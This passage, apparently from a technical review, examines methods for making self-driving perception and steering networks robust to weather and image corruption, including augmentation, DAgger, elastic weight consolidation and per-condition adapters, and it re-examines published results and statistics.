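The objective J is an average, so a network can score well on it while remaining poor at one perturbation. Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-Free Adversarial Training Against Image Corruption for Learning-based Steering*, replaced random severities with the most harmful ones. They used nine basic perturbations: blur, noise, lens distortion, and changes to red, green, blue, hue, saturation and brightness value. Their reasoning was that more complicated effects are roughly combinations of these. Each round of training has three steps:

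1. For each of the nine, test the current network at every severity level and pick the level at which it steers worst.
2. Combine the nine chosen sets of images with the clean ones.
3. Train on the combination, then start again.

In symbols, training seeks the weights θ that solve

max over θ of min over p of A(θ, p),

where A is steering accuracy and p is the set of severity levels. The method is adversarial only in its choice of strength. It doesn't search for harmful pixels, and because it simply tries every level, it also works for effects such as distortion, where computing gradients is difficult. A final stage trains on clean images alone and stops if overall accuracy, including accuracy on perturbed images, begins to fall.

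Shen, Zheng and colleagues report improvements of up to 87% on images with several perturbations at once and up to 77% on kinds of perturbation that the network had not trained on. These are best-case figures and give little indication of the typical gain. The unfamiliar kinds were motion blur, zoom blur, pixelation, JPEG compression, snow, frost and fog. Two of the seven are blurs, and the training set contained Gaussian blur. The researchers also suggest that water drops, Gaussian blur and whitening could simulate snow or frost. By the distance measure above, several of the seven may therefore have been less new to the network than their names suggest. All of the tests used recorded images.

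*Suppress and Diversify* (2026) lists later work on ensembles that combine different augmentations, training recipes that add other constraints on the network, and fine-tuning of the parts of a network least robust to corruption. According to the paper, augmentation remains the dominant approach, and the Munich researchers also chose it.

### SegFormer before and after

For the 2025 benchmark, Lambertenghi and colleagues started from the SegFormer network of the component test. They took scenario 18 of Virtual KITTI, which was not among the network's three training scenarios, and perturbed the clear-weather images at maximum severity. After a single epoch of fine-tuning, meaning one pass through the perturbed images, they tested the network on scenario 20 in six rendered conditions:

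| Condition | IoU before | IoU after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.663 | 0.718 | +8% |
| Fog | 0.365 | 0.520 | +42% |
| Rain | 0.385 | 0.650 | +69% |
| Morning | 0.667 | 0.709 | +6% |
| Overcast | 0.669 | 0.707 | +6% |
| Sunset | 0.685 | 0.748 | +9% |

After fine-tuning, the network segments rainy images almost as well as it segmented clear ones before. Fog improves too, but a large deficit remains.

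The paper's text gives the new clear-weather score as 0.78, a gain of 18%, but its results table gives 0.718. Nothing in the paper settles which is right, but the table seems more likely, because 0.718 fits the modest gains in the morning, overcast and sunset rows, and "0.78" could be "0.718" with a digit missing.

The clear-weather gain is a reason for caution in either case. Scenario 18 gave the network streets and vehicles that it had not trained on before, and more training of any kind might have helped. If the team made a copy of every image with each of the 30 perturbations, the network saw each view about 30 times in a single epoch. The experiment needed a control in which the same network was fine-tuned on clean images of scenario 18 for the same number of steps. Without it, the table does not show how much of the improvement came from the perturbations and how much from the new scenes.

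As a rough correction, suppose new scenes and extra training account for the whole clear-weather gain of 0.055 and would have added the same amount in every condition. The perturbations would then account for 0.100 of the improvement in fog and 0.210 in rain, which are still large effects. But the assumption of equal gains is doubtful, since new scenes might help more where the network is weak. A second control would address this by perturbing the three original scenarios, so that the network trains on new image conditions but no new streets.

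The test weather wasn't wholly new either, because the training mix included fog, snow, brightness and contrast filters. The fog filter is a crude imitation of rendered fog, but by the logic of Mintun and colleagues, it may be similar enough to help. Rain is harder to explain this way, because performance improved more in rain than in fog even though the mix contained no rain filter. Rendered rain may affect the network much as a blend of noise, blur and low contrast would, all of which were in the training mix, or broad training may carry over to unfamiliar conditions. The published scores are consistent with both explanations.

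### The retrained Passat in mud, sun and rain

The 2026 vehicle study tested the same idea on the road. Lambertenghi and colleagues made one altered copy of each of the 292,000 original training images, choosing the perturbation and severity at random. Adding these copies to the originals roughly doubled the data. With 41 camera perturbations, each would appear in about 7,000 copies, or about 1% of the combined set. The experiment with mixtures of noise and blur suggests that such a small share can be enough. Training needs no live camera feed, so the mix could also include effects such as standard rain and fog that were too slow for the driving tests.

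The team then drove the original and the retrained network three times each in five conditions, over the full 450-metre street:

| Condition | Drives completed, original → retrained | Average cross-track error | Average jitter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 3 → 3 | 1.18 → 1.02 | 0.64 → 0.44 |
| Wet road | 1 → 3 | 1.84 → 1.21 | 0.45 → 0.29 |
| Mud on the windscreen | 0 → 3 | 1.78 → 1.34 | 0.27 → 0.38 |
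| Low sun or glare | 0 → 3 | 2.08 → 1.12 | 0.51 → 0.36 |
| Raindrops | 0 → 3 | 1.74 → 1.47 | 0.53 → 0.36 |

The retrained network completed all 15 drives and the original completed 4. The researchers also list heavy cloud as a planned condition but report no separate results for it.

Luck on individual drives is unlikely to explain such a large difference. In the four adverse conditions, the retrained network succeeded 12 times out of 12 and the original succeeded once. If the two networks were equally good and the drives were independent, a difference at least this large in favour of the retrained network would occur about five times in a million. The team also alternated between the networks, so changes in the weather during the day are unlikely to have favoured one of them. The evidence for any single condition is much weaker. Three successes against none would occur by chance one time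 in 20, and the wet-road result of three against one would occur one time in five.

Fifteen successful drives also don't establish that the retrained car is reliable, because they cover less than seven kilometres in total and are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 18% per drive.

Cross-track error fell in all five conditions. Jitter, again measured on the steering commands, fell in four of them and rose in mud. The original network had low jitter in mud, but it failed every attempt there, twice by oversteering and once in a collision, so the low jitter doesn't indicate good driving. After retraining, the largest single steering changes were larger in mud, sun and raindrops. Lambertenghi and colleagues interpret these peaks as brief corrections, which is plausible because the variability of steering changes fell everywhere except in mud, though a passenger might still notice the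 corrections.

These comparisons cover only the part of each drive before a failure. The original network's averages in sun come from very little driving, because it crashed on two of its three drives after 13% and 14% of the route, or about 60 metres.

The Passat experiment is better controlled than the SegFormer one. The altered copies showed the same scenes as the originals, so new scenery cannot explain the improvement. Extra training is also a weaker explanation here, because the original network had trained until ten further passes did not improve its results on the validation images. Testing a third network, trained for longer on clean images, would still have been useful, especially since the retrained network also drove better in nominal conditions.

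A larger problem is that both networks learned to drive on the test street. Augmentation may only have taught the augmented network to recognise that street's landmarks through mud and glare. That would be enough to produce all 15 successes, but it would not help on other streets. Repeating the drives on a street that neither network had seen would test this directly, provided both could drive it in clear weather.

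### How new the real conditions were

Most of the real conditions had a close relative in the training mix:

| Real condition | Closest perturbations in training | Original network under the synthetic version |
|---|---|---|
| Raindrops | raindrops, rain | finished with raindrops at level 5; rain ran too slowly to test |
| Low sun or glare | sun glare, higher brightness | failed under glare at levels 3–5; finished with higher brightness at level 5 |
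| Mud | splatter, cutout | failed under splatter at levels 4–5 and cutout at levels 3–5 |
| Wet road | none close | – |

None of the filters imitates wet asphalt, so the wet road is the best of the four conditions for judging whether the training helps in a condition it didn't include. It is also the condition in which the two networks differed least.

Synthetic raindrops were probably easier for the original network to drive through than real ones. It completed a drive with synthetic drops at the highest severity but failed all three drives with real drops. The comparison is not exact, because the synthetic test used a shorter route that began 70 metres further on. But the failures with real drops came after 35% to 61% of the full route, well past that starting point, so the missing first stretch probably didn't cause them. An engineer relying on the synthetic test would have approved a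 network that failed in light rain or spray.

Yet after retraining on a mix that included the same synthetic drops, the model succeeded three times out of three. A filter too weak to expose a failure can apparently still be part of a mix that repairs it. The improvement may have come from the blur, elastic distortion and cutout also in the mix, since a real drop blurs, bends and partly hides the view. Lambertenghi and colleagues conclude that simple perturbations can bring real gains without closely matching real effects. Their results support that conclusion for this mix and this street, but don't show which perturbations a developer needs.

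### Leaving out one family at a time

Mintun and colleagues liken the perturbations used for augmentation to a small training dataset and those used for testing to a small test dataset. On this view, testing on familiar perturbations doesn't show whether a model can handle new ones. They call for testing on held-out perturbation types that are dissimilar to those used in training.

For the Munich experiments, this would mean leaving out one family at a time. Both used perturbations from six families: noise, blur, weather, distortion, graphic patterns, and colour. The experiment could run as follows:

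1. Train one network on clean images only, and one on clean images plus all six families.
2. Train six more, each with a different family missing. Give all eight networks the same scenes and the same number of training steps, and replace the missing copies with copies from the remaining families.
3. Test every network on the family that it missed and on the real or rendered weather closest to that family.
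4. Repeat the training with different random starting points, so that differences between training runs don't pass for differences between perturbations.

The share of the benefit that survives is

T = (S₋F − S₀) / (S_all − S₀),

where S₀ is the score of the clean-only network, S_all the score with all six families, and S₋F the score without family F. Suppose the IoU in fog is 0.40 for the clean-only network, 0.52 with everything and 0.49 without the weather family. Then T = 0.09/0.12 = 75%, and most of the benefit comes from perturbations that don't imitate weather. If the score without the weather family were only 0.42, T would be 17%, and the gain would depend largely on having practised something like fog.

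The families need some regrouping first. Raindrops belong to the weather family and splatter to graphic patterns, but both put blobs on the image, so a network trained without "weather" would still be trained on images resembling drops on the glass. Mintun and colleagues found that glass blur acted more like noise than blur for the augmentations they studied, probably because it shuffles neighbouring pixels. A tester could use their distance measure to form the groups, or leave raindrops, splatter and cutout out of training together before testing in mud and rain.

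With SegFormer, the whole experiment needs only computing time. Testing eight networks on the road, with three drives per network in each of four adverse conditions, would take 96 drives, fewer than the 119 live runs the vehicle study used to find failures.

### RoCA in low light and motion blur

Augmentation isn't the only way to retrain a driving network for bad images. Yasarla, Han and colleagues (2025), in *RoCA*, at Qualcomm's research division, add a second predictor that acts as a teacher. It stores 7,168 numerical summaries of driving situations, each linked to a path that a human driver took. For a new situation e, it finds the group of stored situations B that fits best and predicts the path

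p = w + κ(e, B) κ(B)⁻¹ W.

Here w is the group's average path and W holds each stored path's deviation from that average. The function κ measures similarity, so paths from similar situations count for more. This method, a Gaussian process, also estimates its own uncertainty, σ². During retraining, the driving network learns to match the teacher's path. The teacher's path can also serve as a label when nobody has recorded the correct path, which lets the network adapt to new conditions.

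The paper presents the uncertainty estimate as a way to give difficult cases more weight in training, but its formula divides the path error by σ², which gives them less. Reducing their weight may be sensible when the teacher's predictions are unreliable.

Yasarla and colleagues applied the method to SparseDrive-S, a network that plans a car's path from several cameras. They tested it on artificially darkened and blurred images from nuScenes, a collection of drives in Boston and Singapore. Path error is the average distance in metres between the planned path and the recorded one over three seconds. The collision rate is the share of planned paths that hit another road vehicle.

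| Network | Low light: path error | Low light: collisions | Motion blur: path error | Motion blur: collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.577 | 0.145% | 0.729 | 0.369% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning with labels | 0.547 | 0.228% | 0.573 | 0.118% |
| RoCA, no degraded images | 0.564 | 0.129% | 0.671 | 0.208% |
| RoCA, adapted without labels | 0.531 | 0.098% | 0.589 | 0.146% |
| RoCA, adapted with labels | 0.526 | 0.090% | 0.541 | 0.104% |

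Ordinary fine-tuning in low light brought the planned paths 5% closer to the human ones, but the collision rate rose by more than half. A path that is closer on average may still pass too near a parked car, so a developer who checked only the path error would have counted this as a success. Collision rates are so low, however, that the rise may amount to a handful of cases among some 6,000, and in a smaller set of turning manoeuvres the rate fell slightly.

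RoCA with labels has the best result in every column. Without labels, it does worse than ordinary fine-tuning on both motion-blur measures. That is a reasonable tradeoff for not needing labels, but it doesn't quite fit the paper's description of the results as on par or better.

In the low-light test, the original network's path error was 0.65 metres on normal images and 0.577 metres on dark ones, and its collision rate barely moved from 0.14%. The paper doesn't explain why darkness appears to have improved the network's planning. Since darkness did so little damage in this test, the low-light gains after retraining can hardly count as repairs. Motion blur is the more informative case because it did real harm. All of these scores come from recorded images.

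The three adapted networks were tested on the same kind of degradation they had trained on. The version of RoCA trained without degraded images comes closer to the held-out experiment. Under motion blur, it cut the collision rate from 0.369% to 0.208%, still well above its 0.13% on normal images.

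## Continual learning for new operating conditions

In the SegFormer and Passat experiments, the networks were retrained on altered copies of recorded images. Those recordings contain few of the views a car sees after its own steering mistakes. When Lambertenghi and colleagues retrained DAVE-2 for the 2025 benchmark, they also collected such views by letting the network drive badly and recording what it should have done. They call this continuous learning.

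### Recording the right commands in shadow mode

The experiment ran only in the Udacity simulator, because Donkey Car has no weather effects:

1. A rule-based expert drove the training roads in clear weather, and DAVE-2 learned to imitate it.
2. DAVE-2 drove two new, randomly generated roads while PerturbationDrive altered its camera images at all five severity levels.
3. During these drives, the expert ran in shadow mode. It computed the right command for the car's current position, but the car followed DAVE-2's commands.
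4. The team fine-tuned DAVE-2 for one epoch on the new images, each paired with the expert's command.
5. The original and the fine-tuned network drove a separate set of test roads in clear weather, fog, rain, snow and four kinds of altered lighting.

The expert combines two standard controllers. Pure pursuit sets the steering. It picks a waypoint at a distance d ahead on the intended path and steers along the circular arc that leads there. If the waypoint lies at an angle α from the car's heading, the curvature of the arc is

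κ = 2 sin α / d.

For a waypoint 10 metres ahead and 5 degrees to the left, κ is about 0.017 per metre, which is a left-hand bend with a radius of 57 metres. A PID controller sets the throttle from the speed error e, the difference between the target speed and the actual speed:

u = K_P e + K_I ∫e dt + K_D de/dt.

The three terms respond to the present error, the accumulated error and how fast the error is changing. The team's version also slows the car when it is far from the lane centre, which gives it time to return.

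Both controllers read the car's position from the simulator and ignore the camera, so even thick fog doesn't affect them. Accurate labels therefore take almost no effort to produce in a simulator. A car on a public street would need a precise map and positioning to produce them the same way. A human could replace the expert, but would have to steer a disconnected wheel while the network drove.

Because the expert ignored the camera, its commands did not account for shifts in the image. If the mix included translation, as the driving tests did, the shifted images had the wrong steering labels.

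### One round of DAgger

The procedure closely resembles a method that Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. In round i, the car follows the mixed policy

π_i = β_i π* + (1 − β_i) π̂_i,

where π* is the expert, π̂_i is the current network and β_i is the probability that the expert is in control. The expert labels every situation that the car reaches. The new examples join all the earlier ones, and the next network trains on the whole collection. In the simplest version, the expert drives the first round and the network drives all the others.

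For ordinary imitation, the worst-case cost of accumulating errors grows with the square of the driving time T. Ross and colleagues give a better bound for a network that has a low error rate ε in the situations to which its own driving leads. If a single mistake costs at most u in total before the expert could recover from it, then

expected cost of the network ≤ expected cost of the expert + uTε.

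If ε is 0.0001 and recovery from any mistake takes at most three bad frames, this bound allows 0.09 bad frames in 300, compared with 9 under the quadratic bound. But this ε is harder to achieve because it includes errors at the edge of the lane as well as in the middle. DAgger's repeated rounds can lower it, and the guarantee requires a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game whose track floats in space, so a kart that leaves the track falls. A simple controller steered from a 25×19-pixel image, and each round added one lap, or about 1,000 examples. Extra laps by the human expert did not reduce falls, because the laps all looked alike and showed no recoveries. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after 5 rounds and never fell after 15.

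The 2025 benchmark stops after one round of fine-tuning. The fine-tuned DAVE-2 makes different mistakes from the original and reaches different positions, for which it has no labels. The team fine-tuned on the new dataset and does not mention mixing in the original images. Leaving them out would not necessarily be a flaw. According to *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018), DAgger's guarantees also hold for methods that update on each new batch, provided their average loss approaches that of the best fixed policy in hindsight, but the guarantees still depend on many rounds.

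A single update is also not continual learning in the usual sense. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016) defines continual learning as the ability to learn consecutive tasks without forgetting how to do the earlier ones. DAVE-2 learned all the perturbations together and had only one earlier ability to lose, driving with clean images in clear weather.

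### Recalculating the driving results

The published table gives success rates and failure counts. The last two columns below are calculated from the failure counts and do not appear in the paper.

| Condition | Published success rate | Failures | Successes on 14 roads | Fisher's exact test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 64% → 78% | 5 → 3 | 9 → 11 | 0.68 |
| Fog | 14% → 57% | 12 → 6 | 2 → 8 | 0.05 |
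| Rain | 42% → 78% | 8 → 3 | 6 → 11 | 0.12 |
| Snow | 35% → 78% | 9 → 3 | 5 → 11 | 0.05 |
| Dawn | 57% → 64% | 6 → 5 | 8 → 9 | 1.00 |
| Moonshine | 21% → 78% | 11 → 3 | 3 → 11 | 0.007 |
| Starry | 21% → 78% | 11 → 3 | 3 → 11 | 0.007 |
| Dark/overcast | 5% → 85% | 7 → 2 | 7 → 12 | 0.10 |

The paper states that it used 15 test roads, but its results fit 14. With 12 failures in fog, the success rate would be 20% on 15 roads (3 successes) and 14% on 14 roads (2 successes), and the published rate is 14%. All but one of the other rates also match 14 roads once the decimals are dropped. Lambertenghi and colleagues designed the set so that the original network would complete 10 of the 15 roads in clear weather. The table shows the expected five failures in clear weather, so one of the ten successful roads is probably missing from the results.

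The exception is the 5% success rate for dark/overcast, which is almost certainly a misprint for 50%. The table lists 7 failures on 14 roads, which gives 50%. No whole number of successes on 14 roads gives 5%, since one success is 7%. Dark/overcast is the darkest of the four lighting conditions, so one might expect it to be the hardest, but a rate near 5% would require 13 failures.

With the misprint corrected, success in dark/overcast rises from 50% to 86%, a gain of about 36 percentage points. The paper's claim of a gain of up to 80% in "the most challenging condition" is therefore based on the misprint. The largest real gains are 57 points, under moonshine and starry skies, and the original network did worst in fog.

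Fourteen roads are too few to establish much about any one condition. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if both networks were equally good. On this test, the evidence of improvement is good for the two night conditions and borderline for fog and snow, while the results for rain and dark/overcast could easily be chance. These probabilities are only a guide, because the test assumes separate sets of roads and both networks drove the same ones. For fog, a paired test would give 0.03 if the fine-tuned network completed both roads the original completed, and 0.11 if it failed on both and completed eight others.

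The overall pattern is more convincing, since successes across the seven altered conditions rose from 34 to 73 out of 98 and no condition got worse. But the drives are not independent, because they repeat the same 14 roads with the same two networks. Another training run might have produced a better or worse network.

The gain of two roads in clear weather is weak evidence of improvement, because the team built the test set so that the original network would fail five times. A second network of equal quality would probably succeed in some of those five cases.

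Steering in clear weather became less steady after fine-tuning. Jitter, measured here from the car's sideways movement, rose from 2.32% to 5.20%. The averages cover only successful drives, so the fine-tuned network's figure includes at least two roads that the original did not complete. Those roads alone are unlikely to explain the increase. If jitter had stayed at 2.32% on nine roads, it would have had to average about 18% on the other two. Higher speed doesn't explain the increase either, because successful drives took longer than before, 35 seconds instead of 28. The network could still finish the route, which supports Lambertenghi and colleagues' conclusion that it retained its original capabilities in nominal conditions, but a passenger would probably notice the less steady steering.

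The network also seems to have learned to use the throttle better in dim light. The average time of successful drives at dawn fell from 73 to 25 seconds, although the two networks completed almost the same number of roads. Jitter at dawn rose from 2.56% to 4.47%, but the near tripling of speed alone would have raised it more, so the car's path was probably smoother.

As with SegFormer, the experiment has no control network fine-tuned on clean drives along the same new roads. A control would be especially useful here because DAgger's labelled recoveries can improve driving even without image perturbations.

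### Measuring what a network forgets

Retraining is harder when a developer adds conditions one at a time, such as fog this year, snow next year and night driving the year after. Training on each new condition changes weights the model uses for earlier ones, which can cause catastrophic forgetting, a sharp loss of earlier abilities.

To measure it, a tester scores the network on every condition learned so far, after each stage of training. Let a(k, j) be the score on condition j after stage k. After K stages, the forgetting of condition j is

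F_j = (highest a(k, j) over the earlier stages k) − a(K, j).

The average of F_j over all conditions except the newest is a common summary. Muralidhara, Stricker and Schuster (2026), in *MILE*, provide the numbers for an example. They trained a SegFormer network on street scenes from Cityscapes, then on Berkeley DeepDrive (BDD), then on the Indian Driving Dataset (IDD), and measured the mean IoU in percent:

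| After training on | Cityscapes | BDD | IDD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 71.8 | – | – |
| BDD | 63.4 | 60.2 | – |
| IDD | 55.5 | 50.2 | 73.5 |

The network forgot 16.3 points on Cityscapes and 10.0 on BDD, for an average of 13.1.

Forgetting alone can't rank methods, because a network that learns nothing new also forgets nothing and gets the best possible score, zero. Muralidhara and colleagues instead report the final score on each condition relative to that of a separate network trained only on that condition. This measure penalises both poor learning and forgetting, but a tester needs the full table of scores to tell them apart.

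Scores measured only after the final training stage can also miss forgetting at earlier stages. In another experiment, the group trained a network on colour images, then thermal images, then grey ones. Its score on colour images fell from 80.2% to 10.3% after the thermal stage and returned to 78.5% after the grey stage. The final score was less than 2 points below the original, but a carmaker that released the network after every stage would have released a version that could barely segment colour images.

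### Replay and elastic weight consolidation

The simplest remedy is replay, which mixes stored images from earlier conditions into each new round of training. DAgger reuses all its earlier data this way. Kirkpatrick and colleagues consider replay impractical for large numbers of tasks because the stored data grow with every task. Storage seems a weak objection for a carmaker, because the Passat's 292,000 training images would take up about 350 gigabytes uncompressed, which fits on one ordinary disk. Retraining time and privacy rules are likelier obstacles.

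If the old images are gone, a second network can generate substitutes. Muralidhara, Schuster and Stricker (2025) tried this in *Domain-Incremental Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving under Adverse Driving Conditions*. They trained a segmentation network first on Cityscapes, then on the fog, rain, snow and night images of ACDC. In the second stage they added 2,975 generated Cityscapes-like images, labelled by the network from the first stage. The score on Cityscapes fell from 61.5% to 29.9%, compared with 41.6% without replay. The group attributes this to unrealistic images and wrong labels. It did not test replay with stored real images in either of its two papers, though that is the comparison a developer would most want.

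Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced, needs no old images. After training on task A, it estimates how important each weight is to that task. Training on task B then minimises

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σ (λ/2) F_i (θ_i − θ*_A,i)².

L_B is the ordinary loss on the new task, θ*_A,i is the value of weight i after task A, F_i is that weight's importance, and λ sets how much the old task counts. The penalty pulls each weight back toward its old value, and the pull is stronger for weights that are more important or have moved further.

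Suppose a weight was 0 after clear-weather training and the loss on foggy images is (θ − 1)², so fog alone would move it to 1. The minimum of the combined loss is at

θ = 2 / (2 + λF).

With λ = 2, a weight of importance 0.01 moves to 0.99, and one of importance 10 moves only to 0.09.

The importance F_i comes from the Fisher information. *Continual Learning* (2020) defines it as the average squared gradient of the log probability that the network gives to its own outputs. For a steering network trained with squared error, this is proportional to the average squared change in steering angle per unit change in the weight. The formula follows from Bayes' rule if what the network learned from task A is approximated by a bell curve around the old weights. It treats the weights as independent and becomes less accurate as training moves them away from their old values.

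Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested elastic weight consolidation (EWC) on handwritten digits with the pixels shuffled differently for each task. With ordinary training, the network forgot earlier tasks. Penalizing changes to every weight equally prevented it from learning new ones. EWC avoided both problems. On sets of ten Atari games, a network trained with EWC learned to play several, while a network with ordinary training never learned more than one.

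EWC helps much less on road scenes. In the Cityscapes–BDD–IDD sequence, it reduced average forgetting from 13.1 to 8.7 points compared with plain fine-tuning, but it also lowered the score on IDD from 73.5% to 67.5%. The two effects nearly cancelled out, leaving a final average over the three datasets of 59.9% with EWC and 59.8% without it.

Distillation, which also needs no old images, trains the new network to reproduce some of the old network's outputs. The evidence is unclear on whether it suits new driving conditions better than replay. Muralidhara and colleagues wrote in 2025 that a 2021 comparison by Kalb and colleagues favored distillation for new domains, but wrote in 2026 that it favored replay.

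### A separate network for each condition

Progressive Semantic Segmentation (PSS), the method that Muralidhara and colleagues proposed in 2025, avoids overwriting by training a new segmentation network for every condition. The car then has to choose the right one for each image. For this, PSS adds a small autoencoder per condition, a network that compresses an image and tries to rebuild it. An autoencoder trained on night scenes rebuilds night scenes best, so the system works as follows:

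1. Pass the image through every autoencoder.
2. Find the one with the lowest reconstruction error.
3. Segment the image with the network for that condition.

Each autoencoder has only 35,000 parameters. Choosing between five conditions took 5.6 milliseconds on a data-centre graphics card, a sixth of the time available per frame at 30 frames per second.

| Method | Cityscapes (clear) | ACDC (adverse) |
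|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 41.6% | 61.8% |
| Distillation | 37.6% | 36.2% |
| Generated replay | 29.9% | 59.7% |
| PSS | 61.5% | 59.5% |
| Joint training on all images | 62.0% | 61.4% |

The autoencoders sorted every test image correctly, so PSS exactly matched the scores of the two separate networks on their own datasets. But Cityscapes and ACDC differ in more than weather, so the autoencoders may have sorted the images by camera or streets. They also reliably separated Cityscapes from SHIFT, a simulated dataset, when both showed ordinary daylight. The paper presents this as a strength, although a weather detector should treat the two alike. ACDC's clear-weather photographs would make a good test, because autoencoders that respond to weather should send them to the Cityscapes network.

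Choosing the wrong network can lower the score sharply. On Dark Zurich, a set of night images that neither network had trained on, the adverse-weather network scored 50.6% and the clear-weather network 11.5%. On a second night dataset, the scores were 55.8% and 19.2%. The autoencoders sent all of these images to the right network, but they had only two networks to choose from.

With five simulated conditions from SHIFT, routing accuracy fell to 77%, but this barely affected segmentation. Compared with perfect routing, PSS lost at most 0.7 points in any condition and gained 0.9 in fog, presumably because most routing errors confused similar conditions, such as daylight and overcast. Plain fine-tuning, by contrast, ended at 29.5% on night scenes, where a separate network scored 77.8%.

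These averages do not show whether the misrouted images were scattered or consecutive. On a real drive they could come in a row, for example at dusk or on entering a tunnel, and several seconds of segmentation at 11% would be far more dangerous than the same number of bad frames spread across the drive. Neither paper reports how many images in a row were misrouted.

The number of networks is also a problem. Four kinds of weather, three light levels and three road types make 36 combinations. Muralidhara and colleagues acknowledge that covering all conditions could lead to a combinatorial explosion.

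### Smaller experts in MILE

MILE, from the same group, replaces the full networks with small add-ons. It freezes a shared SegFormer network and trains a low-rank adapter for each condition. An adapter changes a weight matrix W to

W′ = W + BA,

where B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide. For a 512×512 matrix, which has 262,144 weights, B and A at rank 16 together have 16,384, or about 6%. Over the whole network, each new condition adds about 5%, so 20 adapters take up as much space as one full network.

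To choose an adapter, MILE passes training images from each condition through another frozen network and averages the resulting features into a prototype for that condition. A new image gets the adapter whose prototype has the greatest cosine similarity to the image's features, meaning that the two vectors point most nearly in the same direction. The router needs no retraining when a new condition is added.

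The group trained on clear Cityscapes images first and then on fog, rain, snow and night from ACDC. These are the mean IoU scores after the last stage, in percent:

| Method | Clear | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate networks | 71.8 | 60.1 | 57.8 | 60.0 | 47.9 | 59.5 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 63.3 | 65.4 | 58.2 | 56.4 | 50.9 | 58.9 |
| EWC | 65.5 | 68.1 | 57.9 | 56.0 | 48.4 | 59.2 |
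| Distillation | 66.3 | 65.9 | 58.0 | 55.7 | 39.2 | 57.0 |
| MILE | 71.2 | 70.3 | 64.1 | 65.2 | 50.0 | 64.1 |
| MILE, condition known | 71.2 | 70.6 | 64.2 | 66.2 | 50.0 | 64.4 |
| Joint training | 72.3 | 75.7 | 67.1 | 67.1 | 52.2 | 66.9 |

MILE beats the other sequential methods in every condition except night, where plain fine-tuning scores a point higher. The fine-tuned model had just been trained on night images, so no later training had reduced its performance on them. Routing errors lower MILE's score by 0.3 points on average and by 1.0 in snow.

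Plain fine-tuning caused less forgetting here than in the PSS experiment. SegFormer lost 8.5 points on Cityscapes, while the older DeepLabV3 network lost 19.9 with the same two datasets. The training stages also differed, so the architecture may not be the only cause, but a forgetting score for one network is weak evidence of how much another will forget.

Joint training, which uses all the images at once, gives the best result in all five conditions. A developer who still has the old images and the resources to retrain therefore has no reason to prefer MILE for weather. On the three geographical datasets, MILE does better, averaging 66.9% against 64.6% for joint training, perhaps because one set of weights fits streets in both Germany and India less well.

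Freezing the experts also helps with safety testing. Adding a snow adapter leaves the fog adapter unchanged, so its earlier test results remain valid as long as foggy images still reach it. However, the router may start sending some of those images to the new adapter. Adding IDD lowered MILE's score on BDD from 59.0% to 58.4%, although the BDD adapter had not changed. With perfect routing the score stayed at 59.1%, so the loss came from images that now went to the wrong adapter. A developer would therefore have to retest the router on all the old conditions after every addition.

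Both methods learn from labelled images in a laboratory. They are continual in that they receive the data in sequence, but a car using them would not learn by itself on the road.

### Continual learning while driving

All these forgetting scores come from recorded images, so they are a poor guide to how a car would drive. Few studies have tested continual learning with the network in control of the car, and much of the continual learning research on driving is about predicting the paths of other road users.

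Some methods called continual learning train on several conditions together. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), which covers studies in the CARLA simulator, groups meta-learning and continual learning as approaches that treat each new weather, traffic pattern or town as a task. It describes the learner as sampling from several tasks during training. This prepares the learner to adapt quickly, but avoids the problem of learning tasks in sequence when the old data are no longer available.

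Interest in continual learning for driving has grown in 2026. *ContinualDrive* (2026) proposes a benchmark for repeated updates to learned driving planners. *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) proposes a lifelong learning method, related to DAgger, in which a driving policy learns from its own runs. *The Blind Spot of Adaptation* (2026) studies how vision-language models can lose broad knowledge from earlier training when they are fine-tuned for driving. Its proposed remedy is again an adapter that adds driving skill without overwriting the original model, and the paper reports much less forgetting with strong driving performance.

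Another approach adapts the policy without changing its weights. *Prompt-Driven Domain Adaptation for End-to-End Autonomous Driving via In-Context RL* (2025) gives a policy trained in clear weather feedback on its recent actions as input, so it can correct itself within a single drive. The closed-loop tests covered bad weather and dense traffic. This method avoids overwriting what the policy learned earlier, but the car has to make some mistakes in the new condition before it can adapt, which is acceptable in a simulator but much less so in fog on a public road.

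The missing driving test could be run on the Munich set-up with little effort. DAVE-2 would learn clear weather, fog, rain, snow and night in turn, with the shadow-mode expert providing labels and several DAgger rounds per condition. After each stage, it would drive the 14 test roads in all five conditions. The five stages would require 350 drives, or about three hours at 30 seconds each. Comparing plain fine-tuning, stored replay, EWC and adapters, with five training runs each, would take about 60 hours of driving, plus training time.

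Experiments should also present the conditions in more than one order. In the experiment with colour, thermal and grey images, plain fine-tuning ended with an average of 54.4% when the grey images came last and 33.8% when the thermal images did.
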